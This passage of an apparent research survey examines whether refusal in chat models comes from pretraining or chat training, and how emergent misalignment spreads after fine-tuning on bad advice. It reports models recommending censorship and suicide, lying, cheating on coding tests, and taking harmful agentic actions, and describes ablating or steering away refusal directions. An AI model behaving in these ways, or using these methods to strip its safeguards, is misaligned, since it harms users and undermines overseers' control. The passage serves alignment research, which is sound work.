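| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

Adding good examples had a large effect, and most of it survived chat training. The benefit of filtering also survived, though it was smaller. Adding bad examples raised the article score by 6 points, to about chance level, but puzzlingly, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered model after chat training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for chat training to suppress.

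The result was different when the researchers added bad examples only in a final billion tokens of training. The base model then chose the misaligned action 74% of the time on the article questions. After chat training it still did so 48% of the time, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. Pretraining text about AI can therefore make the finished assistant better or worse, at least on multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained each model only once and did not use RLVR.

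These scores measure what a model predicts an AI will do, not how susceptible the model is to training on bad advice. So Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned all four chat models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Every model became emergently misaligned after training on each of the three, and none of the four kinds of pretraining data consistently protected against this. After the financial training, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

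This is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment depends mainly on stories about evil machines. The filter removed documents that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, or that combined words such as "robot" with words such as "kills", but it did not target human villains. If the persona comes from people in fiction and online arguments, most of its sources were still in the data. The result is also consistent with the persona coming from another source, such as chat training.

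The synthetic documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but these were always about AI. In the closest test of stories about characters, the researchers added 5,219 rewritten public-domain stories about good characters to the last part of pretraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment much less than the documents about specific scenarios did. The researchers suggest this is because much of the text in fiction is plot and setting, and because the scenario documents were closer to the test questions. A novel's villain might have a similarly weak effect per word, although the web contains a great many villains.

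### Changing what a model reads about people

In another pretraining experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. Tice and colleagues, who built their own models from the unfiltered version, describe the filtering as a way to keep a model ignorant of particular technical topics. Filtering protects best against later tampering when developers combine it with safeguards added after pretraining. The experiment shows that leaving out text can have lasting effects on what a model knows, but knowledge of a technical subject is easier to isolate than the general idea of a cruel person.

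*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model were pretrained with different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The more of this text a model was trained on, the better it represented and detected toxic language. Wang and colleagues summarise their toxic persona feature as toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships, so forum abuse is at least as plausible a source for it as fictional villains. The experiment doesn't show whether this text makes emergent misalignment more likely.

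Askin and colleagues tested that link in an artificial setting. They pretrained a small model on sequences of symbols in which each task had two valid kinds of answer, and arbitrarily labelled one kind aligned and the other misaligned. After training the model to give aligned answers everywhere, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for a single combination of task and subject. For a hard task, the misaligned answers spread more widely if the pretraining data had contained a larger share of them. This is causal evidence that pretraining can affect how far a narrow change generalises. But the symbols have no harmful meaning, and the data describes no characters.

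A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with far less text by or about malicious people, then give both the same chat training and train both on the same bad advice. Vetter and colleagues say this was beyond their computing budget, though Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000. Filtering out such text may be the harder part, because it includes satire, political opinion and victims' testimony as well as fiction. Adding text near the end of pretraining would be simpler, and late additions changed the base models most in the AI experiments. If extra villain dialogue made a model more susceptible to training on bad advice than the same amount of ordinary fiction did, that would be direct evidence that such text contributes to the persona.

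## Whether the direction found in base models is refusal or a sense of harm

Much of the evidence for refusal in base models depends on the harmful-minus-harmless direction. In a chat model, this direction mixes harm with refusal, because the model refuses the harmful requests. In a base model that never refuses, the same formula can return a direction that represents only harm.

The formula is still common. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, applies it to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues selected the candidate direction that best controls refusal, but this method helps little in a base model that seldom refuses.

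### How a harm direction can look like a refusal direction

Suppose that one number in an activation tracks how harmful a request is, and another tracks how strongly the model tends to refuse it. In the chat model, harmful requests average 4 higher than harmless ones on the first number and 3 higher on the second, so the contrast is (4, 3). The base model represents harm equally well but has no tendency to refuse, so its contrast is (4, 0). The cosine between them is

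$$\frac{4\times 4 + 3\times 0}{5\times 4} = 0.8$$

The two models share a sense of harm, but the base model has no refusal component. A cosine of 0.8 would usually be strong evidence that the models share a direction, but here it doesn't show that they share a refusal direction.

A low cosine can also be misleading. If researchers measure the chat model at a later token, where the contrast reflects refusal more than harm, that contrast might be (0.5, 3). Its cosine with the base model's (4, 0) is then only about 0.16, even if the chat model represented harm just as strongly a few tokens earlier.

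Steering also gives different results in the two models. Adding (4, 3) to the base model's activations supplies a refusal component that the base model never produces on its own. Adding (4, 0) to the chat model increases only the harm component, so it causes a refusal only if later layers use that component to decide whether to refuse. Interpreting real transfer tests therefore requires knowing how harm and refusal are related in chat models.

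### Harm and refusal in chat models

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying the models' mistakes. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and collected harmful requests that each model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They then compared each activation $h$ with two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered:

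$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means the activation is closer to the first average. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the models had answered mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that they had refused mostly scored negative. At the last template token, just before the answer, the pattern reversed. The activations therefore grouped requests by harm at the end of the request and by refusal just before the answer.

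The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests averaged −0.14.

Even so, the harmfulness direction can cause refusals. Adding it to Llama 3's activations on harmless requests made the model refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The effect was much smaller in Llama 2 and Qwen2. A direction that makes a chat model refuse may therefore represent harm, which the model responds to by refusing.

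To tell the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. On harmless requests, steering with the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things.

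The test has worked better in some models than in others. In the single-author preprint *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a harm direction changed 33% of the answers in a larger Qwen2.5 model. An apparent effect in Llama 3.1 disappeared in a stricter test that matched the lengths of the steering vectors and compared them with random directions.

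Other measurements also show that the two directions are distinct. In Llama 3.1 8B, they diverge most in the late layers, according to *HARC* (2026). *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual chat model, the change in activation that accompanies refusal is almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. In that model, harm was easiest to detect at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers.

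All these results come from chat models. They make it plausible that chat training connects an older representation of harm to a newer mechanism for refusing, but they can't show when either one formed. Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking the harmfulness representation through training as a next step.

### Moving the base model's direction into the chat model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tests whether the base model's direction works in the chat model. The researchers computed a direction in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, selecting the layer and token position that worked best. They added each direction to the chat model's activations on 100 harmless requests and ablated it on 100 harmful ones. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases.

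The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused. "Own direction" means the one computed from that model.

| Model | Harmless, unchanged | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added | Harmful, unchanged | Harmful, own direction ablated | Harmful, base direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 3 | 68 | 27 | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 2 | 75 | 9 | 98 | 0 | 87 |
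| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 SFT | 1 | 100 | 85 | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 | 98 | 1 | 95 |

In Gemma and Llama Instruct, the base direction has little effect whether it is added or removed. The paper concludes that the transfer fails in Qwen too, but removing the base direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as much as removing the chat model's own direction. Qwen's refusals therefore depend on something its base model already represented.

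The direction found in base models could represent refusal or harm. If the chat model refuses because it represents a request as harmful, ablating a harm direction would also prevent refusals. But Qwen's base model had probably seen instruction data in pretraining, so a refusal direction shared by the base and chat models is also plausible. The ablation test can't distinguish between these explanations.

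Adding the base direction to Qwen may have had a weaker effect partly because of scale. The researchers added each direction at its original length, without correcting for differences in activation size between the models. Those differences affect steering but not ablation. The results also don't include a comparison with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 3% to 27% is specific to this direction.

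Adding the base direction made the Llama SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but raised the Llama Instruct model's refusal rate only to 8%. In the base model itself, it produced refusals to 59% of these requests. The researchers suggest that DPO may have reduced the Instruct model's tendency to refuse. However, the SFT model comes from the Tülu 3 recipe and the Instruct model from Meta's, so any difference between the recipes could be responsible.

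Ablating the base direction did not reduce the SFT model's refusals, and ablating its own direction reduced them only to 79%, so the model evidently has more than one way to refuse. Labunets similarly found that ablation had less effect on OLMo 2 after SFT than after DPO.

### What the asymmetry between the two transfers shows

In the opposite test, Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's direction made the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models refuse. In Gemma, the direction transfers well from chat to base but barely from base to chat. In Qwen, the base model's direction works in the chat model for ablation but only weakly for addition.

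The worked example would produce this asymmetry if the base direction mainly represented harm. The chat direction contains a refusal component, which the base model's later layers can turn into words of refusal, while the base direction would have little or no such component.

But the directions found in the Qwen and Gemma base models also controlled refusal in those models. If these directions represent only harm, the base models must already have connected harm with declining, and that connection would be a simple refusal mechanism. Alternatively, the base models may have had a refusal direction, and chat training moved control of refusal to a different one. Either way, the asymmetry counts against the idea that chat training merely strengthened a direction the base model already used, but it doesn't show that the base model had no way to refuse.

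The successful transfer of chat directions into base models also has limits as evidence. A chat direction might work by making "I" or "Sorry" more likely as the first word, and a base model has learned how to continue a sentence that begins that way. Steering would then show that the base model can write a refusal, but not that a harmful request would have the same effect as steering.

### The weak precursor in OLMo-3

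Reblitz-Richardson looked for an early version of the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B by computing the contrast in both the base model and the finished chat model. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, about twice the 95th percentile (0.070) of the study's null comparison, which accounts for how real activations cluster. The similarity is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the directions are still about 81 degrees apart. Splitting the prompts in half and repeating the measurement gave almost the same directions, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine.

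The base direction settled into its final form over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, but its cosine similarity with the chat direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. If pretraining had been gradually building the chat model's refusal mechanism, the two directions should have moved closer together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that chat training largely created the refusal direction and that the base model contains a weak precursor.

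The preprint calls the base direction "proto-refusal", which assumes that it is an early form of refusal. The direction comes from the same contrast between requests, and OLMo-3's base model rarely refused in tests by Neuwinger and colleagues. A representation of harm that was complete before chat training would also be stable late in pretraining and only loosely aligned with a later refusal direction.

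Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal in the OLMo-3 chat model depends on. Using 42 pairs of similar requests that the model judged differently on moral grounds, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other and measured the change along the refusal and moral-judgement directions. Copying only the part along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the full effect on refusal. Copying only the part along 16 directions of moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on moral judgement. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend more on a narrow harm signal than on the model's broader moral representations. However, these percentages are point estimates, and the confidence interval for a closely related difference between refusal and judgement includes zero. The result also may not apply to other models, since Llama 3.1's refusals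 appeared to depend on much broader moral content.

The broader moral representations come from pretraining. After 1,000 training steps, they already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with their form at the end of pretraining, and SFT rotated them once without rebuilding them. But the harm direction lies mostly outside them, so their early appearance doesn't show when the model learned to represent harm.

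### Existing features that respond to new inputs

Chat training could also build a refusal direction from features the base model already has. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that chat training mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones. They trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The SAEs explained about 7 to 8 percentage points less of the variation in the chat models' activations on chat data than in the base models' activations on their own data, so most of the same features were still useful. The drop was smallest for Qwen2.5, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation data in Qwen's pretraining.

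For refusal, the researchers used Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with 65,536 features. They computed the chat model's refusal direction in the usual way, then selected the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the base model, and 64 by the same rule in the chat model. They tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each set. Both sets came from the same SAE, so they differed only in which features responded to harmful requests.

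The two sets shared only five features. The direction rebuilt from the base model's set had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the real direction, and the one rebuilt from the chat model's set had 0.51. Their effects differed much more. In the chat model, ablating the direction from the chat model's set reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while ablating the direction from the base model's set reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the direction from the chat model's set made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the direction from the base model's set.

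The features that respond to harm in the base model are therefore mostly not the ones that control refusal in the chat model. Applying the harmful-minus-harmless formula to the base model's features selected a set with little control over refusal, so the confound does occur in a real model. The features that do control refusal were already in an SAE fitted to the base model, but chat training seems to have made them respond to harmful requests. This is one of the possibilities that Minder and colleagues could not rule out for their chat-only features.

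Two things weaken the conclusion that refusal is only a new use of old features. First, even the better set captured only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, so most of the direction remains unexplained. Second, the researchers measured the chat model at the last template token but the base model at a line break after the request. Zhao and colleagues found that harm dominates at one position and refusal at another within a single chat model, so some of the apparent drift could come from the difference in position. Measuring both models at several matching positions would show how much of the drift does.

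### Whether "I can't" and "I won't" are the same behaviour

The "incompetent refusals" of the LLaMA 1 base model could be an early form of safety refusal if chat models produce "I can't" and "I won't" in the same way.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these two kinds of refusal in chat models. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt might ask how to find the phone number of a fictional target, and another might ask the same about a real but sensitive target. The other two prompts changed these requests as little as possible to make them answerable. All six models refused the first two prompts and answered the other two.

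This design partly removes the confound. The question about a fictional target and its answerable version differ in whether the model can answer them, and neither needs to be harmful. If the direction from this pair resembles the one from the safety pair, the similarity is unlikely to come from harm.

The two directions had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals classified knowledge refusals correctly 80% to 86% of the time. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals correctly only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The differences between the two kinds of refusal were clearest in the final layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first determines that the model will refuse, and the model then specifies the reason. The results fit that conclusion, but some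 of the shared component could represent that a request is unusual or problematic.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found larger differences among 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. The cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals on grounds of safety or content policy formed one group, and responses to unclear requests or requests beyond the model's abilities formed another. The two studies' results may differ partly because Son and colleagues matched the topics of the requests more closely.

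Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, including on harmless requests, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the safety directions produced replies about harm or illegality. LLaMA 1 gave confused replies even though its direction came from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so in that model the contrast seems to lead to the kind of reply chat models give to unclear questions.

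Another result gives some support to Kissane and colleagues' suggestion that LLaMA 1 has a separate direction for incompetence. In the chat models that Joad and colleagues studied, ablating the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But the ablation evidence is not entirely consistent. In a pooled test, ablating the safety direction stopped at most 14% of refusals in any model, while ablating a direction built from all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 70% to 87%.

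Neither study included base models, and Joad and colleagues say they make no claim about them. Chat training teaches models to decline harmful and unanswerable requests in similar words, so it could have created the component that the two kinds of refusal share. If LLaMA 1 already had this component, a direction derived from unanswerable questions should also control its refusals of harmful requests. Until someone tests that, LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals are good evidence that it has a habit of declining, but weak evidence that it has the kind of safety refusal found in chat models.

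### Which senses of "already present" the evidence supports

A base model can represent whether content is harmful, have a direction similar to the chat model's refusal direction, respond to interventions on that direction, or refuse without intervention. The evidence is strongest that base models represent harm. Their activations along the chat model's refusal direction differ between harmful and harmless requests, and OLMo-3's moral representations formed early in pretraining. It is less certain how early base models represent harm in the specific form that chat models later use.

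The second sense has little support. The cosine similarity between the base and chat directions is low in OLMo-3 and very low in Llama 3.1, and the directions are not closely aligned in the smallest OLMo 2 model. The confound strengthens this evidence, because a sense of harm shared by both directions would tend to make them look more alike than the refusal mechanisms are. However, differences in position and prompt format could hide some similarity.

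The third claim holds inside several base models. Steering along the direction produces refusals in Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2, LLaMA 1 and Llama 3.1 before chat training. But the direction may work by representing harm, and it mostly loses its effect in the finished Gemma and Llama Instruct models. The fourth claim holds for some base models when the prompt looks like a conversation. The evidence for it is strongest in models whose pretraining data probably included instructions.

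Some base models can refuse, and chat training probably uses their sense of harm. But the direction that controls refusal in a chat model seems to come largely from chat training. Qwen is the main exception, since its chat model's refusals depend heavily on the direction found in the base model.

A better test would hold harm constant by computing the direction from the difference between harmful requests that a base model refuses and equally harmful ones that it answers. The base models that Kissane and colleagues studied are well suited to this because they refused many harmful requests and answered many others. If the resulting direction controlled refusal in the chat model without changing its judgement of harm, that would be much stronger evidence that the chat model inherited refusal itself.

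## Whether refusal and misaligned personas can change independently

If refusal were only the behaviour of a good character, a model that stopped refusing would also give malicious answers to neutral questions, and a model that became malicious would stop refusing. These predictions need separate tests, because one could fail while the other holds. Even if both fail, a model's character could still affect how readily it refuses.

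### Models without training to refuse

The helpful-only version of GPT-4o is close to a model that never learned to refuse. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of its chat training data. They then used a reward model to train it to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and instructions for dangerous or illegal activities.

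Before any bad-advice training, this model scored 7% on the misalignment test. About half of the misaligned answers were the suicide recommendations mentioned earlier, and most of the others were unrequested lists of insults or reckless instructions. The model showed no sign of general malice on the remaining questions. All three kinds of answer resemble material the model had learned to supply on request, so it may have learned to offer such material unasked without acquiring a malicious character.

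Further fine-tuning supports that reading. Fine-tuning the helpful-only model on harmless human-written data or on examples of cheating on coding tests raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the starting level, but the bad answers stayed in the same few areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice, however, made it misaligned across the whole test, in nearly the same pattern as the safety-trained GPT-4o. The helpful-only model therefore did not have the broad misaligned persona before it was trained on bad advice, though it could acquire one.

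If refusal training suppressed the misaligned persona, a helpful-only model should acquire that persona more easily. But after supervised fine-tuning, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. Reinforcement learning did have a stronger effect on the helpful-only o3-mini than on the safety-trained version, which fits the prediction.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own answers. Suppose a safety-trained model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 attempts and a helpful-only model gives it once in 50. Reinforcement learning then has twenty times as many chances to strengthen that answer in the helpful-only model. In supervised fine-tuning, both models imitate the same bad answers, however unlikely they were to write them. Refusal training may therefore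 slow the development of a bad persona in reinforcement learning simply by making bad answers rarer. The o3-mini comparison also doesn't fully separate a model that refuses from one that doesn't, because the helpful-only version still refuses in some domains.

Training refusal out of a finished assistant may do more damage to its character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an earlier study of helpful-only models in which simple training against refusal produced emergent misalignment and an incoherent character. Training the model to follow a character description reduced both problems. One possible reason is that examples used to train against refusal show an assistant knowingly helping with harm, which suggests a bad character much as deliberately bad advice does.

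*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar spread after removing refusal on a single topic. Misalignment tended to appear in other domains, especially those whose representations in the model overlapped with the chosen topic's. Adding ordinary training data from the affected domains largely restored alignment there, while refusals on the chosen topic stayed low. The result's relevance to personas depends on how misalignment is defined. If it means fewer refusals on other topics, the result shows that refusals on different topics share mechanisms, which is a much weaker claim than that refusal and character share them.

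### Refusing, recognising harm and producing it

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests can still distinguish them from harmless ones. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three models complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. Yet a probe of their late layers still scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one more than 97% of the time.

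The ability to write a harmful answer is separable too. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that this ability depends on. They scored each weight $W$ by

$$I(W) = W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model finds the answer improbable. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that makes the harmful answer more likely. The researchers spared weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks and set the others to zero, which removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all the weights.

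The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under methods that normally get past refusal. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. A model can lack both refusal and the ability to give a useful harmful answer, so a low refusal rate doesn't by itself show how a model responds when it doesn't refuse.

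Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to emergent misalignment, removing weights associated with it before fine-tuning models on narrow bad data. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but became less misaligned elsewhere, and weights found with one subject usually also worked for another. This is stronger evidence than Nadaf's that a separate mechanism produces the broad effect, because Nadaf's model failed to learn even the narrow behaviour.

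The separation is incomplete. The pruned models became more cautious and refused more harmless questions about finance, so some of the weights that support harmful answers apparently also suppress refusal. Chat training may have produced much of the separation. In OLMo-3, harmful answers became easier to remove without damaging other abilities as chat training progressed, especially after preference training. In the base and SFT models, most of the apparent separation depended on refusal and disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal.

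### Misaligned models that still refuse

Betley and colleagues compared models trained to write insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions but were also more likely to refuse harmful requests. This suggests that refusal and good character are separate, since otherwise the more malicious models should have refused less.

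Refusal might survive because emergent misalignment datasets mostly pair ordinary questions with bad answers. Harmful requests hardly appear in them, so the model gets little training to stop declining such requests. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment spreads most readily to prompts resembling the training examples.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide a broader but less direct test. They fine-tuned eight open chat models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared its rate $r$ before and after fine-tuning:

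$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

The score, $\Delta$, is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. If a model's rate goes from 20% to 40%, $\Delta$ is 0.25. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets. The change in refusal is in percentage points across all the test prompts.

| Model | All eight behaviours (Δ) | Anti-human sentiment (Δ) | Dangerous content (Δ) | Change in refusal (points) |
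|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | 0.643 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | 0.275 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.172 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.083 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | 0.105 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | 0.088 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.032 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The two Gemma 3 models are the clearest cases of misalignment without a general loss of refusal. Their misbehaviour rose by more than a fifth of the maximum possible increase, while they refused slightly more often than before.

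The refusal figure is an average over every prompt, though, so it can stay the same when changes cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 50 harmful requests and none of 50 harmless ones. If it later refuses 30 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, its overall rate is still 40%, although it now handles both kinds of request worse.

Refusal and the misaligned persona may have changed independently in Ministral. About half of the items test behaviours for which refusing counts as a good response. If the whole 6.3-point fall in Ministral's refusal rate came from those items, the rate there fell by about 13 points. Misbehaviour on the same items rose by almost half of the most it could have risen, which is probably a much bigger change. Either most of the new harmful answers replaced safe answers that weren't refusals, or refusals rose on other prompts and concealed a larger fall.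 Refusal rates for harmful requests alone would show which explanation is right.

In the table, the three models with the largest increases in dangerous content also had the largest falls in refusal, which suggests the two may be linked. But eight models are too few to establish a relationship, and general damage to the models could explain part of the pattern, since coherence fell in all eight. The study also doesn't closely replicate Betley and colleagues' comparison, because insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 in these open models on the eight questions that such studies usually ask.

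Researchers can also undo a misaligned persona without teaching refusal. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. When they used a similarly small set of correct health advice instead, the score fell to 0.5%.

### Refusal features in misaligned models

The strongest sign that refusal and misaligned personas are linked inside the models comes from Vetter and colleagues, who looked at which features became less active after training on harmful advice. In all four open models, these included features for refusal, responding to a crisis, empathetic language and the assistant's identity.

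The researchers then strengthened the suppressed features in misaligned models, which reduced misalignment about as effectively as weakening the bad persona features did. Their example of a suppressed feature from Llama concerns the assistant's role, so the reduction doesn't have to come through refusal.

The feature changes may not mean that the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Vetter and colleagues measured these changes on the 44 misalignment prompts, many of which, such as the question about ruling the world, don't call for a refusal. They scored the models' answers for misalignment and coherence but didn't test refusal separately. Most of the 200 features that fell the most also had no obvious connection with alignment. Even when the researchers strongly steered Gemma 3 with its jailbreak-persona feature, some caution remained in its answers, which proposed cruel plans but sometimes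 described them as hypothetical.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes emergent misalignment to the erosion of the model's existing alignment. On that account, refusal and good character could decline together because chat training supplied both. Drake and Eberstadt found both a drift towards the base model and a separate movement along a persona direction, which favours a mixture of erosion and persona change. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken refusal through general erosion and separately strengthen a bad character, in which case the two changes would appear together without one causing the other.

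### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li tested for a causal connection between persona and refusal in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They computed a persona vector for compliance, added it at layer 20 of the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and gave each model 313 harmful requests. They sorted the responses into refusals, answers that bypassed refusal, and degenerate outputs, which were incoherent or only fragments of an answer.

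| Intervention | Llama, refusals (%) | Llama, degenerate (%) | Qwen, refusals (%) | Qwen, degenerate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.6 | 69.0 | 25.9 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 56.2 | 31.9 | 38.0 |
| Same, then persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 67.1 | 26.5 |
| Same, then persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 11.5 |
| Same, then persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 31.3 | 38.3 | 33.9 |
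| Same, then random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 37.4 |

Llama almost stopped refusing, but more than half of its outputs were degenerate and only 42.2% bypassed refusal. Qwen still refused nearly a third of the requests. Qwen's results are harder to interpret because about a quarter of its outputs were already degenerate before any steering.

Zhong and Li treat the recovery after removing the persona direction as their strongest evidence that it controls refusal. But the recovery to 96.8% at layer 20 was close to inevitable. Adding $c$ times the persona vector $v$ to an activation $h$ and then removing everything along $v$ gives

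$$h' = h + c\,v, \qquad h'' = h' - (\hat v \cdot h')\,\hat v = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

The result no longer depends on the steering strength $c$, so the second step completely erases the first. Removing a random direction leaves almost all of the added vector in place, so it was very unlikely to restore refusal. The layer-20 result does show that Llama can refuse without its natural component along the persona direction.

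The removals at later layers are more informative because some layers have already processed the added vector by then. Removing the direction at layer 22 restored most of Llama's refusals, and removing it at layer 24 restored about half. Much of the effect therefore depends on how the layers after 22 use the persona component. This fits the paper's view that persona affects whether the model expresses a refusal after it has detected harm. But a vector added at layer 20 can't affect earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't rule out a persona's influence there.

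At layer 20, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, or angles of about 100 and 106 degrees. Cosines with a random direction were below 0.045 in absolute value. Zhong and Li argue that the persona vector can't suppress refusal by directly cancelling it, since the two directions are far from opposite. However, adding a vector with a cosine of −0.18 moves the activation backwards along the refusal direction by 18% of the vector's length, which could matter if the vector is long. Adding the refusal direction back at layer 22 restored Llama's refusals only to 42.8%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised this to 65.5%. Cancellation may explain part of the suppression, but probably not all of it.

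None of the eleven conditions in the main benchmark adds a random vector of the same size. Because so many outputs are degenerate, that comparison would help show how much of the lost refusal comes from the persona and how much from disrupting the model.

A compliant persona also differs from an evil one. It does what the user asks, which is close to a definition of not refusing, and one of the questions used to extract it was a request for information without warnings or caveats. This persona is therefore more comparable to the helpful-only GPT-4o than to a model with emergent misalignment. Zhong and Li also extracted an evil direction and found that antisocial directions made the models more hostile. However, they used only the compliant direction in their refusal tests, and a hostile character might refuse quite often just to obstruct the user.

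### Rewarding a model for breaking its character's rules

Khursheed and colleagues studied this question by training a model to have a known character and then rewarding it for acting against that character. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to avoid harm, be honest, not cheat on evaluations, favour the United States and prefer certain cheeses. The last two preferences are easy to track because the original model did not have them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to certain harmful requests in one round and cheating on coding tasks in a separate round.

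Character training slowed the first kind of learning but did not prevent it. By the end, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to the rewarded kind of request nearly as often as a model without character training. A version whose character had no rule against harm resisted for about as long, so that rule did not cause the delay.

Much of the character survived this training. Lying increased in the original model but barely in the character-trained ones. The cheese preference mostly remained, and extreme misalignment stayed near zero. The preference for the United States often weakened, but it also weakened under reinforcement learning that did not reward breaking the rules, so the loss of refusal can't be the only cause. However, in simulated tasks where the model acts as an agent, every model took harmful actions more often after learning to answer the harmful requests, which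 is some evidence that refusal and misaligned personas are linked.

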